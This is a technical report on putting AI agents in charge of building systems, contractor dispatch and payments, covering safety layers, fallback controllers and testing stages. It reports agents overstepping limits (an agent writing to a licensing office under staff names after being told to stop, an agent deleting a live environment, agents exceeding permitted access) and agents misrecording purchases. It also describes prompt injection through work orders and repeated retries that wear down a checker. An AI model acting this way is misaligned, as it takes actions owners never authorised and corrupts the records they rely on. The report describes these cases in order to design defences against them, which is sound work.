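| Return drinking water to use after a loss of pressure | Act after sign-off | A normal pressure reading doesn't show that the water is clean |
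| Change the disinfectant dose in drinking water | Act after sign-off | Both too much and too little can make people ill |
| Reset an empty lift that is level with a floor | Act after sign-off | A lift technician has to judge the fault and confirm that nobody is in the shaft |
| Set hot water below the limits in the water safety plan | Barred | Bacteria can infect people before any test or alarm reveals them |
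| Close a valve that feeds sprinklers | Barred | The "leak" may be a sprinkler putting out a fire, and someone has to go to the valve anyway |
| Acknowledge, silence, delay or disable a fire alarm, or restart fans that it has stopped | Barred | People may lose the minutes they need to escape |
| Move or restart a lift that is occupied, between floors or stopped by a safety switch | Barred | The car can crush someone or leave them to fall, and remote data can't rule that out |
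| Change a dosing limit or bypass an interlock | Barred | This removes the protection against the agent's other mistakes |

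## Can an agent send contractors and spend money without approval?

An agent with no connection to a lift or a boiler can still send someone to work on one. A work order can put a person in front of live switchgear, on a fragile roof or in a tank without enough oxygen, so permission to issue work orders is a kind of physical control. An owner may still treat dispatch as office work and delegate it early, because turning a fault report into a contractor's visit and then paying for it consists of e-mails, forms and invoices.

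Owners have a reason to let agents send contractors and spend money without approval. Noda's chief executive told Commercial Observer that staff carry out only 15% of the work AI recommends. *The Rise of Agentic AI is Transforming the Skilled Trades*, in Contractor, describes software for contractors that takes customers' calls, judges their urgency and dispatches technicians without constant supervision. If an owner's agent books a visit through a contractor's agent, the technician may be the first person to see the request.

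### From a report to a paid invoice

A tenant might write that meeting room 4 is stuffy again and two people have headaches, and an agent might log a comfort complaint for the morning. The cause may well be a weak fan, but a faulty boiler flue could also be leaking carbon monoxide, which has no smell and can kill. A tenant might likewise report a gas leak as "the heating smells odd". Zhou and Patel tested their agent on 36 carefully written requests that had to specify details such as the equipment, task and period. Tenants rarely write like that, so an agent has to ask about symptoms and smells before it picks a category.

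Older software had moderate success at judging how urgent a request was and which trade it needed. *Opportunities and Challenges of Applying Large Language Models in Building Energy Efficiency* (2023) describes a model built on three years of records from 60 campus buildings. It predicted the right workforce for 77% of requests and the right priority for 88%. Another model, at a healthcare facility, classified 78% of requests correctly. Current language models would probably do better, but overall accuracy is a poor measure here. If one request in 100 is an emergency, software that marks every request "routine" is 99% accurate but misses every emergency.

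The same problem affects vendors' figures. *AI helps UAE landlords manage rising tenant service demands* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports a company's claim that its AI resolves about 90% of residents' enquiries, but doesn't show how the AI handles the few dangerous ones. More than 60% of the conversations take place outside office hours, when fewer staff are available to notice a misfiled emergency.

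Sending the wrong trade usually wastes a visit, as when a plumber arrives for a ceiling leak that comes from an air-conditioning drain. But it is dangerous when a handyman responds to a burning smell and opens the electrical panel. The choice of firm matters too, because a contractor's gas licence or insurance may have lapsed since the last job.

An agent can also accept an open-ended price at 3 a.m., which leaves no limit on the bill, or send a door code to the wrong number, which gives a stranger a way into the building. It can also omit from the work order the hazard that the technician most needs to know about.

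After the contractor's visit, the worst error is to close a job that nobody has inspected. A photograph of a new fan motor may not show that the technician left the guard off. The agent should compare the contractor's account with sensor readings, and someone on site should inspect any repair that affects safety. The job should stay open until the equipment is back in service.

Payment should come after these checks because money is hard to get back. Software with fixed rules can match the order, the record of the visit and the invoice. Fraudsters often send new bank details in a convincing email, so a person should confirm any change by calling a number already on file. Yardi (2026), which sells agents that approve routine invoices, says one customer cut invoice processing time by 86% with Yardi's scanning software. That figure measures speed, not whether wrong invoices were caught.

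### What the contractor needs to know

The owner often knows of hazards that a visiting technician can't see. OSHA's *Assessing, Controlling and Managing Dynamic Hazards* (2020), a training workbook, notes that under the US electrical safety standard NFPA 70E, the host employer shares the location and details of electrical hazards with contractors. For confined spaces on construction sites, the owner informs the contractor in charge of the site, who informs the firms whose workers will go in, according to J. J. Keller (2026), a compliance publisher. Those firms then report back any hazards they find. An agent can do much of this work, such as attaching the asbestos survey to every relevant job and following up on missing replies.

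Each work order should state:

- the known hazards at the place of work and on the way to it
- whether someone has isolated the equipment, and if so who, when and at which points
- which permits the job needs, and who can issue them
- other work nearby, and any machine that can start remotely
- anything that nobody has checked

A stopped machine may still start remotely, so an agent that turns "pump 2 is stopped" into "pump 2 is isolated" in a work order could get a technician killed. The work order should list a machine as "not isolated" unless it includes the name of the person who locked the switch.

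A permit to work is a document that authorises a particular dangerous job under set conditions. SafeContractor's *Guidance Note 12* recommends one for jobs including hot work, such as welding, and work involving roofs, confined spaces, high voltage, asbestos, lifts or pressure systems. It says only a competent person who understands the risks should issue one. Under the US rule on confined spaces, *29 CFR 1910.146*, a person has entered the space when any part of their body crosses the opening. An agent booking an "inspection only" visit could easily overlook that a plumber who leans into a tank has entered it.

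An agent should never issue, extend or cancel these permits, even if someone at a desk approves. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* stresses that a permit does not by itself make a job safe. Safety depends on people checking the isolation, testing the air and talking to the crew. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists common failures, including wrong information about the job, unrecognised hazards and equipment that nobody isolated. An agent could make all of these mistakes and still produce a form that looks complete. It can draft the permit but should leave blank every box that records an on-site check.

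### How readily should an agent call someone out?

A missed emergency can cost far more than a needless call-out. Suppose a night visit costs $400, and a leak left until morning does $50,000 more damage than one that a plumber stops at night. The visit is worth paying for if the chance of a real leak is above 0.8% (400 ÷ 50,000), so the agent should send the plumber even when there is a 99% chance of a false alarm.

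The next example uses the same costs for 1,000 night-time reports a year, of which ten are emergencies. It compares an agent that rarely calls anyone out with a more cautious one.

| | Reluctant agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Call-outs | 15 | 100 |
| Needless call-outs | 8 | 91 |
| Emergencies missed | 3 | 1 |
| Reports judged correctly | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| Call-out fees | $6,000 | $40,000 |
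| Damage from missed emergencies | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $156,000 | $90,000 |

The cautious agent saves $66,000 a year even though it is wrong more than eight times as often, so an owner who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the more expensive one.

A plumber who is repeatedly called out for false alarms may also take longer to arrive the next time. A quick check first, such as reading the water meter or asking a guard to look, often helps, as long as the agent still sends the plumber if nobody answers within a few minutes.

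When lives are at risk, the agent should ignore the call-out fee. If someone reports a gas smell, smoke, suspected carbon monoxide or a trapped person, it should immediately call the emergency service and the on-call engineer, and tell people to leave if staying is dangerous. A fixed list of trigger words should run alongside the language model, so that either can trigger this response. The list will flag "gas" even if the model doesn't, and the model may flag phrases missing from the list, such as "rotten eggs". The agent should not be able to downgrade a report that the list has flagged.

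### A worked set of limits

The owner of an office building might let an agent spend up to $1,000 per job and $4,000 per day, using approved firms only. The owner can set the per-job cap using the rule for when sign-off is worth its cost. If a wrong order wastes its whole price and the reviewer never blocks a sound one, review is worth its cost once the price exceeds (D + k) ÷ (q × s). With the pump example's 2% error rate and 60% catch rate, a delay cost of $7, and $5 of the manager's time for review, the cap is ($7 + $5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60), or $1,000.

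One day under these limits might look like this:

| Time | Job | Price | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Mend a dripping tap | $180 | The agent sends an approved plumber |
| 11:00 | Fix a rattling fan on the roof | $600 | A manager approves the job, and a competent person issues the roof permit |
| 14:20 | Replace a pump motor, split into three orders of $800 | $2,400 | The software counts the orders as one job, and a manager has to approve it |
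| 23:40 | Stop water coming through the switchroom ceiling | Unknown | The agent sends an approved plumber and electrician, and wakes the on-call engineer |

The fan needs approval although it costs less than $1,000, because inexpensive work can still be dangerous. For example, clearing a gutter may cost $150, but a worker could die doing it.

The switchroom leak is a listed emergency, which calls for automatic dispatch, but repairing it is hazardous work, which calls for approval. The owner can satisfy both rules by letting the agent send a plumber without asking but requiring approval before the work starts. Turning back a plumber who is already on the way costs only a call-out fee. On arrival, the plumber waits outside the switchroom until an authorised person has made it safe.

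A daily cap could cause harm if routine jobs used it up before a leak started. Emergencies therefore need a separate budget, and when that runs out, the agent should call a person instead of refusing the job. The owner also needs a monthly cap, since $4,000 a day adds up to $1.46 million a year.

FMJ, a facilities management journal, recommends a stricter approach. Agents would start with read-only access and later draft work orders for approval, and anything involving safety, finance or compliance would always go to a person. This is a sensible way to start, but as a permanent rule it would require a manager to approve even the repair of a dripping tap, because every contractor's visit costs money. The manager would then have less attention for more serious problems, such as the roof.

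### How agents have dealt with suppliers

Much of the evidence comes from shops. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has let them run vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase of the vending trial, the agent became reliable at finding goods and setting workable prices for customers who dealt with it honestly, though a person still checked its purchases. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent research prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A building owner could similarly require the agent to search the hazard records before every work order.

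Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. The gift shop's agent, Luna, was also lenient. It approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop with no staff, and the shop was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

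Such an agent would probably also agree to a contractor's extra charges. BuildOps sells contractors an agent that searches technicians' notes for billable parts, fees and time missing from the job. Those charges may be fair, but the owner needs someone willing to question them.

Record-keeping was another weakness. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists gave an agent orders for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter of authorisation, but it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. During a storm, a building agent could receive just as many requests at once. The job record should therefore show a contractor as booked only when the firm has confirmed, even if the agent has already noted the booking as made.

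The café's agent, Mona, shows why permits need particular protection. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, then did so again under a colleague's name after being told to stop. On a building site, the equivalent would be a plausible permit for a place nobody had inspected, signed in a real engineer's name. Telling the agent not to do this is not enough, so the permit system should require a login that the agent doesn't have.

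Willison argues that people should check any outgoing action that affects others. That is right for messages to authorities and new suppliers, but too strict for routine orders to a plumber who has agreed to take them from an agent.

These cases are anecdotes, mostly from the companies running the trials, and some of the people involved were trying to trick the agents. The vending trial also used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna did manage a simple dispatch, finding painters on the review site Yelp, instructing them by phone and paying them after the job. Hiring contractors this way is fine for painting a shop but not for repairing a gas boiler.

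The table assumes that the payment and permit systems enforce their limits without relying on the agent.

| Action | Level of authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call the emergency services and on-call staff about gas, smoke or a trapped person | Act and report | A needless call costs little, and a missed one can cost lives |
| Send an approved firm to a listed emergency | Act and report | The owner can turn the firm back, and hazardous work still waits for a person |
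| Order routine, non-hazardous work within the caps | Act and report | The caps limit the loss |
| Pay an invoice that matches the order and the record of the visit | Act unless vetoed in time | Payment can usually wait a few days, which gives a manager time to object |
| Use a new firm, exceed a cap or accept extra charges | Act after sign-off | The agent may be too easy to persuade |
| Order hazardous work | Act after sign-off | Someone has to check the hazards, the isolation and the firm's competence |
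| Close a job that affects safety | Act after sign-off | Someone on site must have inspected the work |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Barred | A fraudster may have sent them, and a person has to call the supplier |
| Issue, extend or cancel a permit to work | Barred | The permit is only as good as the checks that people make on site |
| Record equipment as isolated without a named person's confirmation | Barred | A technician may trust the record and reach into a live machine |

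## What limits must surround an agent that acts alone?

Under the tables for power, cooling, water and contractors, an agent may act alone only where relays, interlocks or spending caps operate independently of it. An owner could instead write the limits into the agent's instructions, which is cheaper but much weaker. A model instructed to keep supply water below 10°C may apply the limit to the return sensor instead. It may also accept a forged email changing the limit, or breach the limit to clear the fault sooner. Explicit written rules helped the models in Pochampally's benchmark but didn't eliminate their errors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents exceeded their permitted access during an evaluation that year.

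*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a laboratory coating machine. The machine's existing control software enforces the agent's limits, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions.

Security agencies are cautious even about agents with such limits. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. It also advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved. The guidance is voluntary, and it does not rule out letting an agent start a standby pump, as long as something other than the agent determines whether starting it is safe.

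### From the equipment outwards

The innermost layer is the interlock, such as a flow switch that stops a chiller's compressor when water stops flowing through the chiller. The agent may read the switch but should be unable to change it. On the coating machine, the agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. Some of the project's other rules, including human authorisation for a new pair of coating materials, exist only as written policy. An owner should check which of a building's limits do too.

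The next layer is a checker, which tests each command before it reaches the equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes one for a language-model agent on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command takes a single path, where the same code asks four questions in order:

1. Is this setting on the list that the agent may change?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
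3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the limits on step size, on total change per hour and overall, and on the wait between changes?

If the software accepts the command, it writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses. The third question is easy to forget, but a technician who has just closed a valve by hand may be working downstream, and an agent that reopens the valve could hurt them.

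Limits on the size and rate of an agent's changes give people time to notice a mistake. If an agent can move an office setpoint by at most 0.5°C every 15 minutes, a mistake caught within an hour will have moved it by no more than 2°C. Fixed limits don't show whether the plant will respond as expected, so Vyas and colleagues added a simulation for setpoint changes.

A checker outside the model also keeps working when the model changes. *APEXA* (2026) required commands to motors at an X-ray research facility to pass five fixed checks, including limits on speed and range, and tested the checks with four models from three companies. The motor controller was simulated, and the tests covered only dangers the designers had thought of.

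Reading a value back doesn't prove the equipment moved. Many buildings use the BACnet protocol, which ranks competing commands by priority, with lower numbers winning. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026), a test system for lighting accepted a command at priority 8 and reported "Property was updated", although a command at priority 2 was already active and would have overruled it. Owners can give the agent a weaker priority than the operators, so a manual override always wins. The checker has to enforce that priority, because an agent free to choose its own could pick a stronger one.

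The outermost limit is the agent's permissions. The agent needs its own account, which CISA wants to be distinguishable in the logs from those of people and other machines. When an incident opens, the account might get access to two pumps and one valve for 30 minutes, and only a person or a fixed rule should be able to extend that access. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* cites a stricter system for laboratory equipment, which ties each authorisation to a single operation.

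If a permission expires after the agent has stopped one pump but before it has started the other, the building has no flow. Control should therefore pass to the fallback controller when a permission expires, so that the plant isn't left halfway through a job.

### The AWS disruption

A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows why an agent shouldn't inherit an engineer's permissions. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in one of the AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, attributed the disruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

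The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a newspaper report that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had enquired about it. Amazon told the press that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also rejected the newspaper's report of a second AI-related disruption at AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in the company.

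Both accounts are open to doubt, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. But both describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon argues that a person could have caused the same disruption, but that also supports external limits, since they would stop a person too.

A building agent with the BMS engineer's login could make a similar mistake. It might clear a controller fault by restoring the factory settings, erasing ten years of adjustments. Giving the agent its own account, without permission to use the reset command, would prevent that.

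### A simple controller behind a complex one

If a bad command is blocked, something must still run the plant. The Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, provides a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A complex controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the plant, and a monitor switches control to the backup if the plant approaches an unsafe condition. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used the design to test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update controllers while they were running.

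The simple controller can be less capable than the complex one. In a cooling plant, it might run every available pump and hold the water at 7°C, which wastes electricity but keeps the servers cool until morning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The agent may be much more capable, but it keeps its authority only while the monitor allows. Engineers can verify the simple controller only for a defined range of conditions, so one proven safe with two working chillers may not be safe with one chiller.

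This design suits commercial language models, whose inner workings an owner can't inspect. *ADMITBench* (2026) points to a version called Black-Box Simplex for such controllers. In principle, the owner can also replace the model without redoing the safety analysis. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove this under certain conditions in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. One condition is that the agent can reach the equipment only through the checker, so a forgotten remote-access login would void the guarantee. Another is that every action the checker approves must leave the fallback controller able to recover.

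The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while there is still time to stay within the limit. Suppose a server hall has a limit of 32°C and warms by 1°C a minute after a fault, and the fallback controller needs four minutes to stop the rise. The monitor has to switch at 28°C or below. If it switched at 31°C, still below the limit, the hall would reach 35°C.

A watchdog is a timer or monitor that takes control away when the agent fails. The simplest kind acts when the agent stops sending a signal every few seconds. This detects a crash, but an agent stuck on a wrong diagnosis can keep sending signals, so the watchdog also needs its own readings from the plant. It should run on separate hardware. In a BACnet system, it must also cancel the agent's last command, which may otherwise stay active after a crash and override the fallback controller.

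Handing control from the agent to a fallback controller can disrupt the plant. If the agent has left a cooling valve 70% open and the controller calculates that 30% is enough, a sudden jump could send a pressure surge through the pipes. The controller can instead start from 70% and close the valve by five percentage points a minute, which takes eight minutes. Many simple controllers also add up past errors to decide how hard to correct. A controller that keeps adding errors while the agent is in charge may overreact when it takes over, so it has to track the actual valve position until then. In an emergency, a fixed rule should override the gradual handover.

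*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* includes a fallback controller in its minimum package for any near-term use of a language model, along with trusted source documents, a log of prompts and outputs, and human review of anything closely related to safety.

### One bad command

Suppose a technician reports that chilled-water pump 1 is noisy. The agent starts pump 2 and then sends a command to stop pump 1. Pump 2's motor is turning, but its coupling has sheared, so it moves no water. If pump 1 stops, water will stop flowing through the running chiller and could freeze and split the tubes.

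| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may stop and start both pumps during this incident, so the command passes |
| Fixed rule | Another pump must be running, and pump 2's status is "running", so the command passes |
| Simulation | The model assumes that a running pump moves water, so the command passes |
| Rate limit | This is the first pump to stop in the past hour, so the command passes |
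| Watchdog | A flow meter shows too little water, so the watchdog takes control away from the agent |
| Fallback controller | It restarts pump 1 if a local switch shows that nobody is at the machine, but the flow needs time to recover |
| Interlock | A separate flow switch stops the compressor before ice forms |

Four layers let the command through, and two of them relied on the same misleading status signal. A better fixed rule would require pump 2 to deliver a measured flow before pump 1 may stop. This would require a flow meter on each pump, because a single meter on the shared pipe would still show pump 1's flow.

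### Where the layers fail

Several safety layers can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of unsafe commands. If they fail independently, one unsafe command in 10,000 gets through. But if 2% of unsafe commands come from a sensor fault that misleads all four layers, at least one in 50 gets through, 200 times as many. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, says the central open problem is combining existing safety mechanisms into one design with an overall guarantee. Until someone solves it, multiplying the layers' failure rates will probably make a plant look safer than it is.

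Adding identical sensors or software doesn't help much, because the copies can share a fault. *GURU* cites operating experience from digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. Two temperature sensors of the same model in the same pipe can also fail in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or ways of sensing. For a pump, a flow meter and the motor's power draw are a better pair than two status signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, for example by listening to the pump.

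If nothing measures the difference between a safe and a dangerous situation, no checker can make up for it. Suppose a stopped fan produces the same readings whether or not a technician is inside. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies here:

a + b + d ≥ 1

Here, a is the chance that the checker approves a dangerous start, b is the chance that it refuses a safe one, and d measures how far the readings differ between the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the readings are identical, d is 0, and a checker that refuses only 5% of safe starts must approve at least 95% of dangerous ones. A better model wouldn't change this, but a local switch that shows when someone is working on the fan would, because it would raise d.

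Repeated attempts can also defeat a checker. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If the agent keeps submitting different unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50, assuming the checker's errors are independent. An agent can do this without being malicious, because planners normally try again after a refusal.

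Retries did rescue many of the weaker model's runs in Vyas and colleagues' experiments. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting how often the agent can fail for the same reason, and telling it exactly which limit it broke. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a simulated heating and cooling controller, is stricter and switches to fixed rules after a single invalid reply. Wan and colleagues have the checker work out the full set of safe actions from the plant's condition. If every action in that set really is safe, it doesn't matter how many proposals the agent makes.

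A series of individually safe steps can still end in danger. If a pump feeds three parallel branches, closing the valves on two of them is harmless, but closing the third leaves the pump running against closed valves. A separate limit on each valve would allow all three steps, so the checker has to test the whole plant's condition after each step, with a rule such as "at least one branch stays open".

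Wan and colleagues' guarantee adds the checker's risk at every step to the risk that remains in the design, so small risks also add up. An agent that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. To keep the checker's share below 1% a year, the risk per decision would have to average less than about one in ten million. For an agent that acts 50 times a year, an average below one in 5,000 would be enough. An owner who wants a strong guarantee therefore has good reason to let the agent act rarely and leave routine adjustments to a conventional controller.

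Some plants, such as the cooling for a server hall, have no safe state to return to, because switching them off is dangerous. If the server hall from the earlier example warmed by 2°C a minute, the monitor would have to switch at 24°C. A hall that normally runs at 25°C would already be too warm before the fault began. Software can't fix this, so the owner needs a faster standby system, stored cold water or an automatic way to cut the heat load.

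Several agents can also work against each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. An energy agent might raise the chilled-water temperature to save electricity, and a comfort agent might then speed up the fans to cool the warmer rooms. The fans use more electricity, so the energy agent raises the temperature again. Each action stays within its limits, but the plant becomes less efficient and loses its spare cooling capacity.

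A shared command path could prevent this by letting only one agent at a time control linked equipment. The owner would decide in advance which goal comes first. Asking the agents to check each other is less reliable because similar models can share blind spots, as the two agents in Anthropic's vending trial did. Reid and colleagues add that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

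### False readings and hidden instructions

An attacker may not need access to the equipment if they can change what the agent reads. A false temperature reading can make a harmful action look sensible. Text can be just as dangerous, because a language model may follow an instruction that an attacker has put in an email, manual or work order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vyas and colleagues consider it a credible threat as soon as a model reads plant documents, and Bilal and colleagues list both hostile text and falsified operating data among the threats to agents in IT operations.

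The basic defence is that the agent should never gain authority from text it reads. A work order can be a reason to inspect a pump, but a line such as "the safety limit no longer applies" should have no effect, because the limit is set in software that doesn't read work orders. The agent should take manuals only from a library that a named person maintains. It should treat an email as unconfirmed even if the sender is familiar, since someone may have taken over the account. These checks reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a genuine supplier can send a document that someone else has altered.

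Checking sensor readings against physics can help expose false ones. The heat that chilled water carries away equals its flow times its specific heat times the temperature difference. At 20 litres a second and a difference of 6°C, that is about 20 × 4.2 × 6, or 504 kilowatts. A chiller would typically draw roughly 100 kilowatts to remove that much heat. If its meter shows 10 kilowatts, at least one reading is probably wrong, and the agent should lose its permission to act until someone finds out which. This check also catches ordinary sensor failures, and an attacker would have to falsify several readings consistently to pass it.

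CISA recommends that the OT network push data to the AI system, using a one-way link if the data goes to a business network, so that the AI has no standing access to the equipment. This works well for an agent that only recommends actions, but an agent that carries them out needs a connection back into the OT network, which weakens the protection.

The owner can keep that return path narrow by limiting the agent to a short list of coded requests, such as "start pump 2", sent to a gateway inside the OT network that runs all the checks. Someone who took over the agent could then send only those requests. They could still wear out a pump by starting and stopping it all day, so the gateway also has to limit the number of starts. Staff also need a physical switch that cuts the return path and leaves the plant on its fallback controller, and they need to know where it is.

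## What evidence should come before an agent is allowed to act?

Interlocks, checkers and fallback controllers contain an agent's mistakes, but an owner also needs to know how often the agent makes them. Results from other buildings help only a little, because the agent will depend on this building's sensors, drawings and records. Reid and colleagues recommend testing agents in stages that gradually increase the possible harm: simple simulations, isolated tests under realistic conditions, a small pilot, and then full use with monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, the owner should find out why before going further. The owner can also replay past incidents at the start and test the agent on real controllers before the pilot.

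### Six stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Whether the agent finds the cause from the data available at the time | What would have happened if it had acted | It proposes no barred action, and engineers rate its choices at least as highly as those made at the time |
| Simulation with injected faults | How it handles rare faults and combinations of faults | Faults that nobody modelled | The checker blocks every dangerous proposal, and the plant recovers at least as often as under the existing procedure |
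| Real controllers, not connected to live plant | Whether commands, limits and the fallback controller work on the actual hardware | Stuck valves, leaks and people near machines | The fallback controller takes over in time in every forced failure |
| Shadow mode | How good its first decisions are on live data | The effects of its actions | It goes a year without a dangerous proposal, and engineers can explain every disagreement |
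| Action after sign-off | Whether the plant responds as expected | How the agent performs without a reviewer | Its error rate, counted before any correction, is low enough for this action |
| Action within limits | The real failure rate, slowly | That a rare failure won't happen | The owner widens the limits only on new evidence |

In a replay, testers give the agent the alarms, trends and documents from an old incident, up to the moment when someone had to decide what to do. They have to remove everything written later, since a work order that reads "replaced tower fan motor" reveals the answer. Each incident needs several runs, some with the instructions reworded, because small changes in wording can change what an agent does. An AI model can mark the answers, but Reid and colleagues advise first checking its marks against human marks. The testers should also hold back some incidents, because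 if they adjust the agent until it passes a set of 60, its results on those 60 no longer show how well it would handle new ones.

A simulator lets testers combine faults that would be unsafe to create together on real equipment, such as a failed pump and a flow meter stuck at its last reading. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends simulation for this reason but warns that the simulator needs validation too. To validate it, an owner can feed it data from a past chiller trip and compare the predicted water temperatures with the recorded ones.

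Physical tests also reveal problems that simulations tend to miss, such as hardware delays. In the third stage, testers connect the agent and the building's controllers to a simulated plant, with lamps in place of the pumps. They then crash the agent halfway through a pump changeover, let its permission expire and unplug its connection.

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and decides what it would do, but does not act. The software records each decision before the engineer acts and hides it from the engineer, so that neither influences the other. Reviewers then assess the cases where the two disagree, without knowing which decision came from the agent. A faulty sensor can lead both to the same wrong decision, so agreement doesn't prove that a decision was good. Shadow mode also tests the later steps of a response poorly, because once the engineer has started pump 2, for example,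 the agent sees the results of the engineer's choice instead of its own. The trial should last a year, because a cooling plant that runs well in July may go wrong during the switch to winter operation.

During the sign-off stage, the reviewer may quietly correct the agent's mistakes, making it look better than it is. Reid and colleagues warn that extra oversight in a pilot can hide problems that appear when people step back. The owner should therefore count every refusal or edit by the reviewer as an agent error until someone has checked it. When the agent first acts alone, it might control one pump during working hours, with an engineer on site.

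Owners will have to produce most of this evidence themselves, because none of the studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* went beyond a short pilot. According to the review, some modest jobs are ready for trials, including tidying up sensor names and helping operators search documents. These are good starting points because the later stages depend on accurate names and documents.

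### How many clean trials?

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, an owner needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A site with 50 such incidents a year would take 60 years to collect them. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the site would then need 95 years of incidents. Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

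Nobody will run the same agent for 60 years. Reid and colleagues point out that adding a tool or rewording a prompt in effect creates a different agent, and changing the model surely does. If the model changes twice a year, each version handles about 25 incidents at that site, and a perfect record shows only that its failure rate is below about 12%. That is enough evidence for the standby pump in the earlier example but far too little for the transformer.

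Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin writes that a reliable conclusion would take an absurd number of driving miles. Bayesian methods, which combine the results with a prior estimate, would require similar calculations.

Pooling incidents across sites gathers evidence faster, but it assumes that the sites are alike. Sixty sites with 50 incidents each produce 3,000 trials in a year. Suppose the agent never fails at 59 of them but fails 2% of the time at one site with a mislabelled valve. It would still have a 36% chance of getting through the year without a failure at any site. The owner would then conclude that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, which is true of the average but 20 times too low for the site with the mislabelled valve. An earlier edition of IEC 61511, the safety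 standard for process plants such as refineries, accepts experience with a component only from similar operating profiles and physical environments (IEC, 2003).

Pooling also assumes that the trials are independent, but copies of one model may all respond to a heatwave in the same way. If incidents come in groups of ten that all get the same response, 3,000 incidents count as 300 independent trials and show only that the failure rate is below one in 100.

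Simulation is faster still. One computer can complete 30,000 runs of 40 seconds each in two weeks, and if all of them succeed, the simulated failure rate is below one in 10,000. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor to estimate the real one. A factor of ten would raise the estimate to one in 1,000, but choosing the factor means judging how realistic the simulation is. Running 20 faults 1,500 times each also provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a 21st, so Reid and colleagues prefer deliberate stress tests to repeated runs under normal conditions.

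Near misses, meaning dangerous commands that a checker, an interlock or a person stopped, are more common than accidents and so provide evidence sooner. If one dangerous command in 50 gets past the protection, 60 incidents without a dangerous command would put the rate of such commands below 5%, and the rate of harmful ones below one in 1,000, after little more than a year. This works only if the owner knows what share of dangerous commands gets through. If the share is one in five, the upper limit on the rate of harmful commands is one in 100. The share may also differ between kinds of error, because checkers mostly catch the mistakes their designers expected.

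### What safety engineers would accept

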